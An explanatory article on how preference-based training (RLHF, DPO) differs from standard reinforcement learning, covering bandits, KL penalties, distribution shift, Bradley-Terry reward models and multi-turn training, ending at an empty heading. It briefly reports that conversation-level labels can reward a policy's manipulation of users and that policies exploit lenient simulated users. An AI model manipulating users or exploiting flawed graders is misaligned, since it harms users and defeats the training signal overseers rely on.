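# How preference-based training differs from standard reinforcement learning in exploration, distribution shift and reward hacking

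## What reinforcement learning, bandits and preference training are

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a number that scores the result, and changes so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In standard RL, the score comes from the environment. For example, a chess program is scored on whether it wins or loses, and a simulated robot on whether it walks or falls over. Preference-based training uses comparisons instead. A person or another model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like the preferred one. The best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), helped turn language models that only continued a text into assistants such as ChatGPT. RLHF takes its algorithms and most of its vocabulary from standard RL, so the terms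 below apply to both.

### States, actions, rewards and the Markov decision process

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, illustrates the parts of reinforcement learning with a thermostat that learns to keep a room at 70°F. The *state* is the current temperature. The *action* is to turn the heater on or off. The *reward* is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The *transition* is how the state changes after an action. The room warms with the heater on and cools with it off, at a speed the thermostat cannot change. The *policy*, written π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. One example is "on below 70°F, off otherwise". Training starts from a policy that turns the heater on and off more or less at random. Over many attempts, the actions that led to reward become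 more probable.

A *rollout* is one sampled run of the policy, a sequence of states, actions and rewards from a starting point to an end. "Trajectory" and "episode" are common terms for the same thing in the literature.

A Markov decision process (MDP) collects these parts into one mathematical object. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, a reward function $r(s_t, a_t)$ and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action alone, however the process arrived there. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward:

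$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here τ is a rollout of $T$ steps, and the symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all the rollouts that the policy might produce, each weighted by its probability. That probability is a product:

$$\Pr(\tau) = \rho_0(s_0) \times \pi(a_0 \mid s_0) \times p(s_1 \mid s_0, a_0) \times \pi(a_1 \mid s_1) \times p(s_2 \mid s_1, a_1) \times \cdots$$

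The first factor, $\rho_0$, is the probability of starting in a given state. The remaining factors alternate between the probability of the policy's action and the probability of the environment's response, and training can change only the action probabilities.

The discount factor, γ, makes early rewards count more than late ones. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps, and 0.84 if it arrives after 17 (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

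In an MDP the policy receives the whole state, but often only an observation that reveals part of the state is available. This harder case is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. For example, a robot in a maze observes only the corridor in front of it, and several places in the maze might look the same. The policy does better if it also uses its earlier observations and actions.

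### Contextual bandits

Many decisions have no sequel. A website chooses an advertisement for the page that a visitor has open, the visitor clicks or does not, and the next visitor arrives regardless. This is a *contextual bandit*: one context, one action, one reward, and then a new context on which the action had no influence. In the notation of the MDP the transition probability no longer depends on the previous state or the action, and a rollout lasts a single step. The objective loses its sum and its discount factor:

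$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x, a)\right]$$

where $x$ is a context that comes from some fixed distribution $D$. Murphy's second example is a clinical trial, in which the context is a patient's characteristics and the action is the treatment.

Bandit problems are named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits." A gambler facing several machines with unknown payout rates sees only what the chosen machine pays. The gambler must therefore divide coins between the machine that looks best so far (exploitation) and machines that might turn out better (exploration). All reinforcement learning involves this tradeoff, but bandit problems are simpler because actions don't affect later states.

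### Model-based reinforcement learning

Trial and error can take a very large number of trials, which matters if each one wears out a robot or takes an hour. *Model-based* RL uses some of the experience to learn how the environment works. It estimates $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ and the reward function from recorded transitions, then uses these estimates to plan, either by searching ahead through imagined sequences of actions or by computing a good policy for the fitted MDP. A model-based thermostat would estimate how fast the room warms and cools, then try out heating schedules on the fitted equations instead of on the room. In practice, as Murphy describes, model learning and planning alternate. The partly learned model yields a better policy, that policy collects new data in the real environment, and the new data improve the model. *Model-free* methods adjust the policy, or an estimate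 of how much reward each action leads to, directly from experience without learning a model of the environment.

("Model" has an unfortunate double life here. In model-based RL it means a model of the environment. The language model in RLHF is the policy.)

### On-policy and off-policy data

Training data also differ in where the actions came from. *On-policy* data are sampled from the current version of the policy, while *off-policy* data come from any other source, such as an older version, a different policy or a human demonstrator. Some algorithms can learn from either, but others need samples from the current policy, including proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that early RLHF systems used. PPO is a policy-gradient method. It samples actions and uses their rewards to adjust the network's parameters, making better actions more probable and worse ones less so. Each update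 changes the policy, so data sampled before the update become off-policy. A fixed dataset is therefore off-policy for nearly all of training.

### The three stages of RLHF

RLHF begins with a language model trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a vast body of text. Such a model can produce many facts but is awkward to use. Lambert gives one of them, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an Arizona senator and a list of calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, a version of the same size with further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

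RLHF is designed for tasks where people can recognise a good answer but cannot write down the reward that standard RL would need. Lambert, in *Lecture 1* of the course that accompanies the book, points out that people can easily tell which of two poems is better though they could not write a masterpiece, and can recognise a helpful answer though they have no formula for "helpful". The usual RLHF recipe has three stages.

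**Supervised fine-tuning.** People write or collect prompts paired with good responses. Training raises the probability that the model gives to each token of those responses, as in pretraining but on a much smaller and more select set of texts. This stage uses no reward. The resulting model answers questions in the expected format and normally becomes the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, from which later training starts.

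**Reward modelling.** The fine-tuned model produces two or more responses to each of many prompts, and a person or another model marks which of two is better. These preference labels are used to train a second network, the reward model $r_\phi(x, y)$, which takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number. Training pushes the preferred response's score above the rejected one's, using the Bradley–Terry model to convert the difference in scores into the probability that one response is preferred to the other.

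The last stage is **policy optimisation**, which is the RL proper. For each batch of prompts from a dataset, the training program samples a response to each prompt from the current policy, scores the responses with the reward model, subtracts a penalty for straying from the reference policy, and updates the policy with PPO or a similar algorithm. Reward learning and policy learning are separate processes, and according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), they can run fully asynchronously.

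The datasets can be modest. By Lambert's count, InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model that made this recipe standard, used roughly 10,000 examples for the first stage, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 prompts for policy optimisation.

The third stage maximises the following objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x, y)\right] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

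The objective is to find the policy that maximises the reward model's average score for responses $y$ to prompts $x$ from the dataset $D$, minus a penalty for distance from the reference policy. The coefficient β sets the weight of that penalty. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), optimise the same objective without training a separate reward model.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a given prompt,

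$$\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

and the objective averages this over prompts. The recipe is to sample responses from the new policy, ask how much more probable each is under the new policy than under the old one, and average the logarithms of those ratios. If the policies agree on every response the result is zero, and otherwise it is positive.

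Suppose, for example, that a prompt has only two possible responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and training moves the policy to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence (with natural logarithms) is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the reference policy had given the favoured response a probability of only 0.001, the same 0.9 would produce a divergence of about 5.9. The divergence is therefore small when training favours a response the reference policy already gave often, and large when it makes a very rare response common. Swapping π and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ generally gives a different number, so the common phrase "KL distance" is imprecise.

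Suppose the first response in the even case scores one point more than the second. Raising its probability from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the expected reward by 0.4. With β = 0.1, the penalty is about 0.04, which is less than the gain. With β = 2, the penalty is about 0.74, so keeping the probability at 0.5 is better than raising it to 0.9.

The penalty helps preserve what the model could do before RLHF, when it already wrote fluently and encoded a good deal of knowledge. Standard RL mostly lacks this reason for a penalty. A thermostat controller, for example, starts with a random policy that is not worth preserving.

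### Verifiable-reward training

A program can check some responses, such as the answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution or code that must pass tests. *Verifiable-reward training* (often called RLVR, for "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards") uses the result of that check as the reward, commonly 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The rest of the loop can look the same as the third stage of RLHF, in which the model samples a response to a prompt from a dataset, receives a score and is updated. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses one formal description for both, with one prompt, one response and one score from either a rule-based checker or a reward model. The research institute Ai2 added a small stage of this kind to its open model Tülu 3 in 2024, using about 10,000 prompts. The Chinese company DeepSeek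 gave it a far larger role in its reasoning model R1 early in 2025. R1's final stage combined checked answers on reasoning problems with preference-based reward models for general requests. One language model may therefore be trained with several of the methods described here, sometimes two at once.

### Agentic reinforcement learning

In *agentic RL*, the language model works through many steps using tools or an environment that responds to its actions. Zhang and colleagues formalise this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Besides writing text, the policy can take structured actions, such as running a search query or a command, to get new information or change the environment. The next state depends on the policy's action and on chance, and the policy observes only part of it. Reward may come at the end of the task, for progress along the way, or both. A recent example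 is *Lean4AgenticRL*, a system that Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) built for software repair and command-line work. The model explores a task inside a container (an isolated software environment), makes a plan and carries it out, and a verifier then returns +1 or −1 for the outcome. Wang, Friedland and colleagues added rewards for completed stages of the plan and a penalty of −1 for certain useless tool calls, because an outcome reward alone gives the same credit to the productive and redundant steps of a successful rollout. They report that most current agentic training still relies mainly on the outcome.

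The table shows the usual form of each loop. For RLHF, the last column separates reward model scores, which take little compute and arrive with every response, from preference labels, each of which requires a new judgement.

| Training loop | Who or what supplies the states | Who or what supplies the reward | Is the reward learned? | Does fresh feedback arrive during training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
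| Contextual bandit | The outside world, whatever the policy did before | The outside world, for the chosen action only | No, though the learner may fit an estimate of it | Yes, one reward per action |
| Model-based RL | The environment; during planning, the learned model of it | The environment; during planning, usually a learned estimate | In planning, usually yes; in the environment, no | Usually, as the policy collects new transitions |
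| RLHF | A dataset of prompts | A reward model fitted to preference labels | Yes | New scores for every response; new preference labels only in online versions |
| Verifiable-reward training | A dataset of problems | A program that checks the response | No | Yes, one check per response |
| Agentic RL | A set of tasks for the first state; after that, the environment in reply to the policy's actions | Usually a program that checks the outcome, sometimes with rewards for single steps | Usually no | Yes, observations at each step and a reward for each rollout |

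## Where the training situations come from

The prompts in RLHF come from a fixed dataset. A bad answer to one prompt doesn't affect which prompt comes next, so the mix of prompts stays the same throughout training, however much the policy changes. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) formally models the prompts as independent draws from one fixed distribution.

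In agentic RL, only the first prompt arrives that way. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) divides what the policy observes afterwards into user feedback and tool results, and both depend on what the policy has just done. For example, a coding model that misreads an error message may edit the wrong function and, three steps later, be working in a repository that no competent engineer would have produced and nobody chose as a training example.

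This difference depends on whether training uses single responses or many steps, not on who supplies the reward. Verifiable-reward training on mathematics problems also draws from a fixed dataset, and Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017, using simulated robots and Atari games, that preference labels can train a policy in a true MDP.

A fixed source of prompts has the practical advantage that adding more prompts solves a shortage. *Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Li, Xu and Yu, 2023) bounds the shortfall of a trained policy by two terms, one for errors in the reward model and one for having only a finite sample of prompts. Prompts without preference labels reduce the second term, because the reward model can still score answers to them. In a synthetic bandit with 50 labelled comparisons, the shortfall was 0.32 when the policy trained on the labelled prompts, 0.20 when it trained on 100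 unlabelled ones, and 0.19 with 500. In agentic RL, extra starting tasks help only with the first state, because later states depend on the policy.

### One action or a sequence of tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, so even a single answer looks like a series of decisions.

The bandit description treats the whole response as one action, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^500 possible actions for responses of 100 tokens. Cai (2025) recounts in *One Framework to Rule Them All* that researchers on interactive machine translation were already treating a full translated sentence as one action before today's chatbots existed.

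The other description is the token-level MDP. *From r to Q* (2024) defines the state as the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action as the next token, and the transition as appending that token to the text. If the state is "The capital of" and the action is "France", the next state is "The capital of France". This transition rule is deterministic and known in advance.

The two descriptions give the same objective. In the product that gives the probability of a rollout, every environment factor now equals 1:

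$$\Pr(\tau) = D(x) \times \pi(y_1 \mid x) \times 1 \times \pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times 1 \times \cdots = D(x)\,\pi(y \mid x)$$

The product of the token probabilities is the probability of the whole response. If the reward arrives at the end and there is no discounting, the expected reward is therefore the average of $r(x,y)$ over prompts from $D$ and responses from π, as in the bandit. The equivalence also holds when single tokens are rewarded, because the prompt and response together determine every intermediate state, and the sum of the token rewards can serve as $r(x,y)$. The gradients are also the same, because the logarithm of the response's probability is the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities.

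Foster and colleagues call the token-level problem "statistically equivalent to contextual bandits" for this reason. In a general MDP, the learner must use some of its experience to learn where actions lead. In the token-level problem it already knows, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this as the main appeal of the bandit description.

Verifiable-reward training has the same structure. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) examines its use with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group average. The paper argues that, under these assumptions, GRPO amounts to a form of filtered supervised fine-tuning, in which the model generates responses and trains on the good ones. The title is stronger than the argument warrants, because a bandit problem is still a reinforcement learning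 problem and the training data still come from the current policy. But the paper is right about the structure, since a long chain of reasoning doesn't by itself turn a single-response task into a task with an environment.

### What the token description adds

Equivalence in the statistical sense leaves room for practical differences, and the first is credit assignment: working out which parts of a response earned the reward. Three quantities from standard RL help here. The value $V_\pi(s)$ is the average reward still to come if the policy π continues from state $s$. The action value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the same average when the first action is $a$. The advantage is the difference between them:

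$$A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$$

In bandit-style training, Lambert explains, the program computes one advantage for the response and copies it to every token, so a correct opening gets the same blame as a fatal error in the third line. Token-level training fits a network to estimate the value, or expected score, of each prefix. If the expected score falls from 0.6 to 0.1 at the error, the tokens there get most of the blame. Lambert cautions that the reward model in RLHF still scores the whole response, so information about single tokens has to come from the fitted estimate. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) replaces this single reward with a reward for each token.

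Describing generation token by token also makes it natural to restart from the middle of a response. The program feeds a partial text to the model, samples several continuations and compares their scores. In *Regressing the Relative Future*, Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) call this "trivially achievable" for text, although assuming that such restarts are possible is a strong assumption in general RL.

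*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) gives an example of how much restarts can reduce the number of steps a learner needs. The learner starts at one end of a row of 50 states, and the reward is at the other end. In each state, two of the three actions lead backwards. Acting at random, the learner needs about 10^15 steps on average to reach the reward. If it can restart close to the reward, it needs only a few. For language models, Foster and colleagues prove that exploring from partial responses can reduce computation, given some further assumptions about the model. In agentic RL, whether a restart is possible depends on the environment. A program can restore a software container from a saved copy, but it can't undo sending an email.

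### What changes when the policy changes

Kakade and Langford also proved an identity, now known as the performance difference lemma, that makes the difference between a bandit and an MDP exact. They stated it for discounted rewards. For a task of $T$ steps without discounting, it reads

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim d_t^{\pi'},\; a_t \sim \pi'(\cdot \mid s_t)}\left[A_\pi(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

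where π is the old policy, π′ is the new one, and $d_t^{\pi'}$ is the distribution of states that the new policy reaches at step $t$.

To prove this, we sum the reward plus the change in the old policy's value, $r_t + V_\pi(s_{t+1}) - V_\pi(s_t)$, over every step of a rollout of the new policy. The intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus $V_\pi(s_0)$, whose average over rollouts is $J(\pi') - J(\pi)$. The average of each term, given the state and the action, is the advantage.

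A bandit has one step, and its context comes from $D$ under either policy:

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi'(\cdot \mid x)}\left[A_\pi(x, y)\right]$$

In preference-based training, changing the policy changes only the distribution of responses. In the MDP, it changes the distribution of states as well as actions, because the new policy chooses different actions and reaches different states. Data from the old policy may show which actions are better in the states it visited, but contain almost nothing about the states the new policy will mostly visit. Kakade and Langford call this a "measure mismatch".

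Training can make the mismatch worse. Another of their examples has only two states, and the policy initially spends 80% of its time in the first and 20% in the second. Gradient training makes it more likely to stay in the first state. Its share of time in the second then falls as low as 10^-7, so it rarely gets the experience it needs to improve there, and the reward stays flat for a very long time. This can't happen with a fixed prompt dataset, because if 20% of the prompts are about chemistry, that share stays at 20% throughout training.

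Small errors also cost more when they affect later states. Suppose that at each step a policy has a 1% chance of entering a state from which it does not recover, such as a deleted file or a false belief about the task. The chance that this happens at some point in 50 steps is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

If the policy earns one point for every step that ends in a working state, it loses about 11 points on average over 50 steps and about 37 over 100, so doubling the length of the task more than triples the loss. If the same policy instead answers unrelated prompts and fails on 1% of them, it loses an average of half a point over 50 prompts and one point over 100.

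Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove a general bound of this kind. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the average distance between the action probabilities of two policies at step $i$, measured on the histories that the reference policy produces. If no single reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in size, then over $H$ steps

$$|J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}})| \le R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H-i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

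A deviation at the first step counts $H$ times, because it can spoil every step after it, while one at the last step counts once. With a constant ε, the total grows with the square of the length. For the 50-step example, this worst-case bound allows a loss of 25.5 points, more than twice the actual loss.

The average loss over 50 steps is about 11 points if the policy never recovers from a bad state, but only about one point if it has a 50% chance of recovering at each later step. This difference is the main argument for training the policy on its own rollouts. Wang and colleagues give the example of a mathematics tutor that makes a small mistake in an early turn. The student objects, and the conversation no longer resembles the expert dialogues in the training set. Training the tutor on its own conversations gives it practice in correcting itself that it would not get from those dialogues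 alone.

### Drift within a long response

In a long response, too, each token the model writes becomes part of the state for every later token, so an error in the first line can spoil the rest. RLHF might therefore seem to have the same problem of compounding errors as an agent, and the bandit description might seem to hide it.

In the bandit description, the drift appears within the action distribution, $\pi(y \mid x)$, which is a product of many token probabilities, so small changes multiply. If training makes each token of a 500-token response 2% more probable, the whole response becomes about 20,000 times more probable. The KL penalty measures all of this drift. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) prove in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that the divergence between two policies over whole rollouts equals the sum of the divergences at the individual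 steps, averaged over the states that the new policy visits. The token-level lemma and the bandit lemma likewise give the same total, but in the token-level lemma part of the change is in the prefixes, while in the bandit lemma all of it is in the response.

Whether the drift does harm depends on where the training responses come from. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to continue prefixes that people wrote, but afterwards it has to continue its own, a mismatch called exposure bias. PPO trains the model on its own responses, including its bad starts and what follows from them.

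Agentic RL differs because the model doesn't write the whole history. Some of it comes from elsewhere, such as the output of a command or a customer's reply. The training program can compute the probability of any response by the model, since the model supplies the probability of each token, but it has no formula for the probability of the text that comes from elsewhere.

### Conversations as the middle case

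A conversation lies between the two. The transitions within the policy's own turns are known, as with any other text, but the user's reply depends on what the policy wrote and has an unknown distribution. Gao and colleagues write the next user message $x_{h+1}$ as a random draw from $T(\cdot \mid s_h, y_h)$, where $s_h$ is the conversation so far and $y_h$ is the model's latest response. Training code reflects this split. In *MIMESIS* (2026), the history that the policy reads includes user messages and tool outputs, but the policy loss excludes them.

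The simplest way to train on conversations is to take recorded dialogues, treat everything before the last turn as a long prompt, and train the model only on the final response. This reduces a multi-turn problem to a bandit problem. But as Gao and colleagues point out, another policy wrote the earlier turns. Once deployed, the trained model has to continue conversations that it has shaped itself.

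Judging one turn at a time has a second weakness. Suppose a user asks a vague question, and one response answers at once while another asks for details. A direct answer is usually better, but sometimes the question leads to a much better answer two turns later. A rater who compares the two responses has no way to tell. Lang and colleagues therefore collect preference labels on whole conversations that start from the same situation. The label then covers the long-term effect of each turn. (It also rewards any influence the policy gains over the user's later replies, which can include manipulation.)

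In the experiment that tested this, a teacher model has to explain a topic to a student model. The teacher doesn't know at the start how the student prefers to learn, for example through class discussion. Google's Gemini Ultra supplied the preference labels and judged the results. The table shows how often it preferred the conversations of a model trained on whole conversations to those of a model trained turn by turn with RLHF.

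| Training on whole conversations | 770-million-parameter model | 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF with a reward model for conversations | 55% | 82% |
| MTPO, mixture version | 72% | over 90% |

MTPO (multi-turn preference optimisation) compares conversations from the current policy with one another. In place of a reward model, it uses a model that predicts which of two conversations the judge would prefer. The mixture version blends in the reference policy for these comparisons.

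In one baseline, the labels also covered two responses in a single turn, but the judge compared them only after both conversations had run to the end. That should remove most of the rater's difficulty. With a smaller model as judge, RLHF on whole conversations still won 59% of the comparisons against this baseline. Lang and colleagues suspect that such labels go out of date because they measure how a response turns out under the policy that finished the conversation, and training then changes that policy.

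A second experiment replaced the teacher with a car dealer whose reward is the sale price, so that preference training could be tested against ordinary RL. RL with direct access to the price reached an average reward of 58.4. MTPO, which learned only from comparisons, a weaker signal, did nearly as well at 57.1.

Gao and colleagues combine whole-conversation rewards with restarts, in a method named REFUEL. The current policy talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn. There it writes two different responses, $y$ and $y'$, and continues both conversations to the end. A reward model scores the two complete conversations. On average, the difference between the scores equals the difference in value between the two responses:

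$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(\text{conversation via } y) - r(\text{conversation via } y')\right] = Q_\pi(s_h, y) - Q_\pi(s_h, y')$$

REFUEL adjusts the policy's probabilities to match this difference, then collects new conversations with the updated policy. Its advantage over single-turn training methods appeared in the later turns, where a shift in histories should do the most damage. Gao and colleagues also report that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way beat a 70-billion-parameter one in long conversations. Their guarantee for the method contains two coverage terms, one for states and one for responses. In a single-turn task, the state term would equal 1 because every policy faces the same prompts.

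All of these gains come from simulated users and model judges, so they are better evidence about the training methods than about how people would rate the results. A second theorem by Wang and colleagues bounds the gap between simulated and real performance by $R_{\max}\sum_i (H-i)\,\delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ is the average distance between the simulator's replies and those of real users at turn $i$. This bound has the same form as the one for the policy's own deviations. Training in a simulator therefore can introduce a new source of compounding error even as it removes another.

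Wang and colleagues found that language models simulate users poorly when they are only instructed to act as users. These simulators accept wrong answers or give away the correct one, and the policy learns to exploit this. Interactive training improved the results, and fine-tuning the simulator on real conversations before training the policy improved them further.

*Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) uses conversations from the policy's latest round of deployment instead of a simulator or pairwise labels on long conversations, which it notes are often impractical to collect. The recorded histories are therefore at most one round out of date. For each history, the method scores new candidate responses without playing out the turns that would follow.

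## Where the reward comes from

A simulator can compute a walking robot's reward from the robot's position and speed, but a dataset of prompts doesn't include a rule for computing rewards. Preference-based training has to derive them from labels that record only which of two responses is better. Most methods do this with the Bradley-Terry statistical model from 1952.

### From comparisons to scores

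The *Bradley–Terry model* assumes that every response has a hidden reward, and that the gap between two rewards determines how often raters prefer one response to the other:

$$\Pr(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The symbol ≻ means "beats", and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in rewards into a probability. Suppose three responses have rewards 2, 1 and 0. The first beats the second with probability σ(1), or about 0.73, and beats the third with probability σ(2), or about 0.88. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. Under this model, raters can disagree or make mistakes, and they do so most often when the responses are close in quality.

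The reward model $r_\phi$ is a network that estimates these hidden rewards. Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded labels most probable, which means minimising the loss

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. If the network scores the preferred response one point higher, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If it scores that response one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and the gradient that widens the gap is nearly three times as strong (0.73 against 0.27).

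If 100 raters compare the same pair of responses and 73 choose the first, the loss is lowest when the first response's reward is about one point higher than the second's. If the pair has only one label, the loss on it keeps falling as the gap widens, without limit. The network still learns gaps of a sensible size because it uses the same parameters to score many similar pairs, and some of their labels conflict.

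Raters often supply more detail than this loss uses. Lambert describes scales with five or eight levels, from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other. Developers then reduce these ratings to a binary signal for reward-model training. He also points out that the preferred response need not be correct, since both responses may be wrong to different degrees.

### What the labels leave open

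If we add 100 to all three rewards in the example, they become 102, 101 and 100. The gaps stay the same, so the win probabilities do too, and no number of labels could distinguish the two sets of rewards. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, because raters only compare responses to the same prompt, so a score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another doesn't mean the first answer is better.

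RLHF can tolerate this. For each prompt, the policy that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each response's probability under the reference policy grows or shrinks according to its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to 1. To check that this is the optimum, solve the formula for $r(x,y)$ and substitute the result into the objective:

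$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π*.

With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, equal reference probabilities and β = 1, the optimal probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 100 to each reward doesn't change them, because it multiplies every exponential and their normalizer $Z(x)$ by the same factor, which cancels.

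This works only because the policy can't influence which prompt comes next. In an MDP, labels that only compare two actions in the same state would leave an arbitrary constant in each state's reward, and training would favour states whose constant happened to be large. Raters therefore also have to compare across states, for example by judging whole rollouts from the same starting point.

A label has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information, and usually less. Suppose two responses differ by one point and either is equally likely to be the better one. The rater picks the worse response 27% of the time, so the label provides 0.16 bits about which is better. At a gap of two points, it provides 0.47 bits. A label may also have to cover more behaviour than a standard reward does. Wu and Sun (2023) point out in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*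 that a standard RL learner gets a reward at each step, while a preference label compares two complete rollouts.

### Noisy rewards and repeatable errors

A bandit learner gets noisy feedback, but the noise averages out. If a website shows an advertisement 10,000 times and gets 500 clicks, its owner knows that the click rate is 5%, give or take about 0.2 percentage points. Each click or missing click is an unbiased sample of that rate. (Clicks may be a poor measure of what the owner really wants, but they're an unbiased measure of clicks.)

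A reward model always gives the same score to a given prompt and response, so any error in that score repeats on every rollout that produces the response. If the model overrates a particular long-winded answer by half a point, averaging the scores from 10,000 samples of that answer leaves the half-point error unchanged.

In the closed form for the optimal policy, overrating a response by $e$ points multiplies its odds by $\exp(e/\beta)$, a factor of about 148 when $e = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$. More rollouts only bring the policy closer to this mistaken optimum. Correcting the error requires new labels or another source of reward.

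### Few labels, many scores

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect. In Lambert's example, a small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 and delivers labels in weekly batches over six weeks. Scoring a response takes only one pass through a network, so the number of scored rollouts can differ greatly from the number of labels. A claim that RLHF is cheap or expensive is therefore unclear unless it specifies whether it refers to labels or scored rollouts.

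*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports using 66,000 preference pairs to train the reward model that scored helpfulness. At one bit each, those labels hold at most about 8 kilobytes of information. The reward model then scored new responses during 400 steps of RL. If each step used 512 responses, as in an earlier stage of the same training, it scored up to 205,000 responses that had no preference labels.

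A program that checks responses can supply rewards without preference labels. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model related to DeepSeek-R1, learned only from rule-based rewards. Its training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 responses each, or about 5.3 million checked responses.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, a theoretical comparison of the two approaches, traces it to the observation that the reward can be written in terms of its own optimal policy. Solving the closed form above for the reward gives

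$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is hopeless to compute, since $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the gap between two responses to the same prompt, and there the term cancels. DPO replaces π* with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and puts the gap into the reward model's loss:

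$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The quantity $\beta \log\big(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$ is DPO's *implicit reward*. It is high for a response that training has made more probable than it was under the reference policy. With β = 0.1, a one-point gap in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected responses means that training has multiplied the odds of the preferred one over the rejected one by about 22,000. Small changes to the probability of each token in a long response are enough to produce a factor this large.

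DPO makes the same assumption about raters as RLHF and fits the same labels. RLHF then samples new responses and scores them, while standard DPO trains only on the recorded pairs, so its policy gets no feedback on the responses it would now produce.

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* compares RLHF and DPO in a simplified setting with linear rewards and a matching class of policies. The error bound depends on the dimension of the reward for RLHF and of the policy for DPO, so RLHF has the advantage when labels are scarce and the reward has fewer dimensions than the policy. If no reward in the class matches the true one, RLHF keeps a constant error that more labels can't remove, whereas adjusting β can make this error shrink in DPO. The DPO result assumes that the policy class still contains the optimal policy, which is a strong assumption when the reward class doesn't contain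 the true reward.

### Turning preferences into rewards

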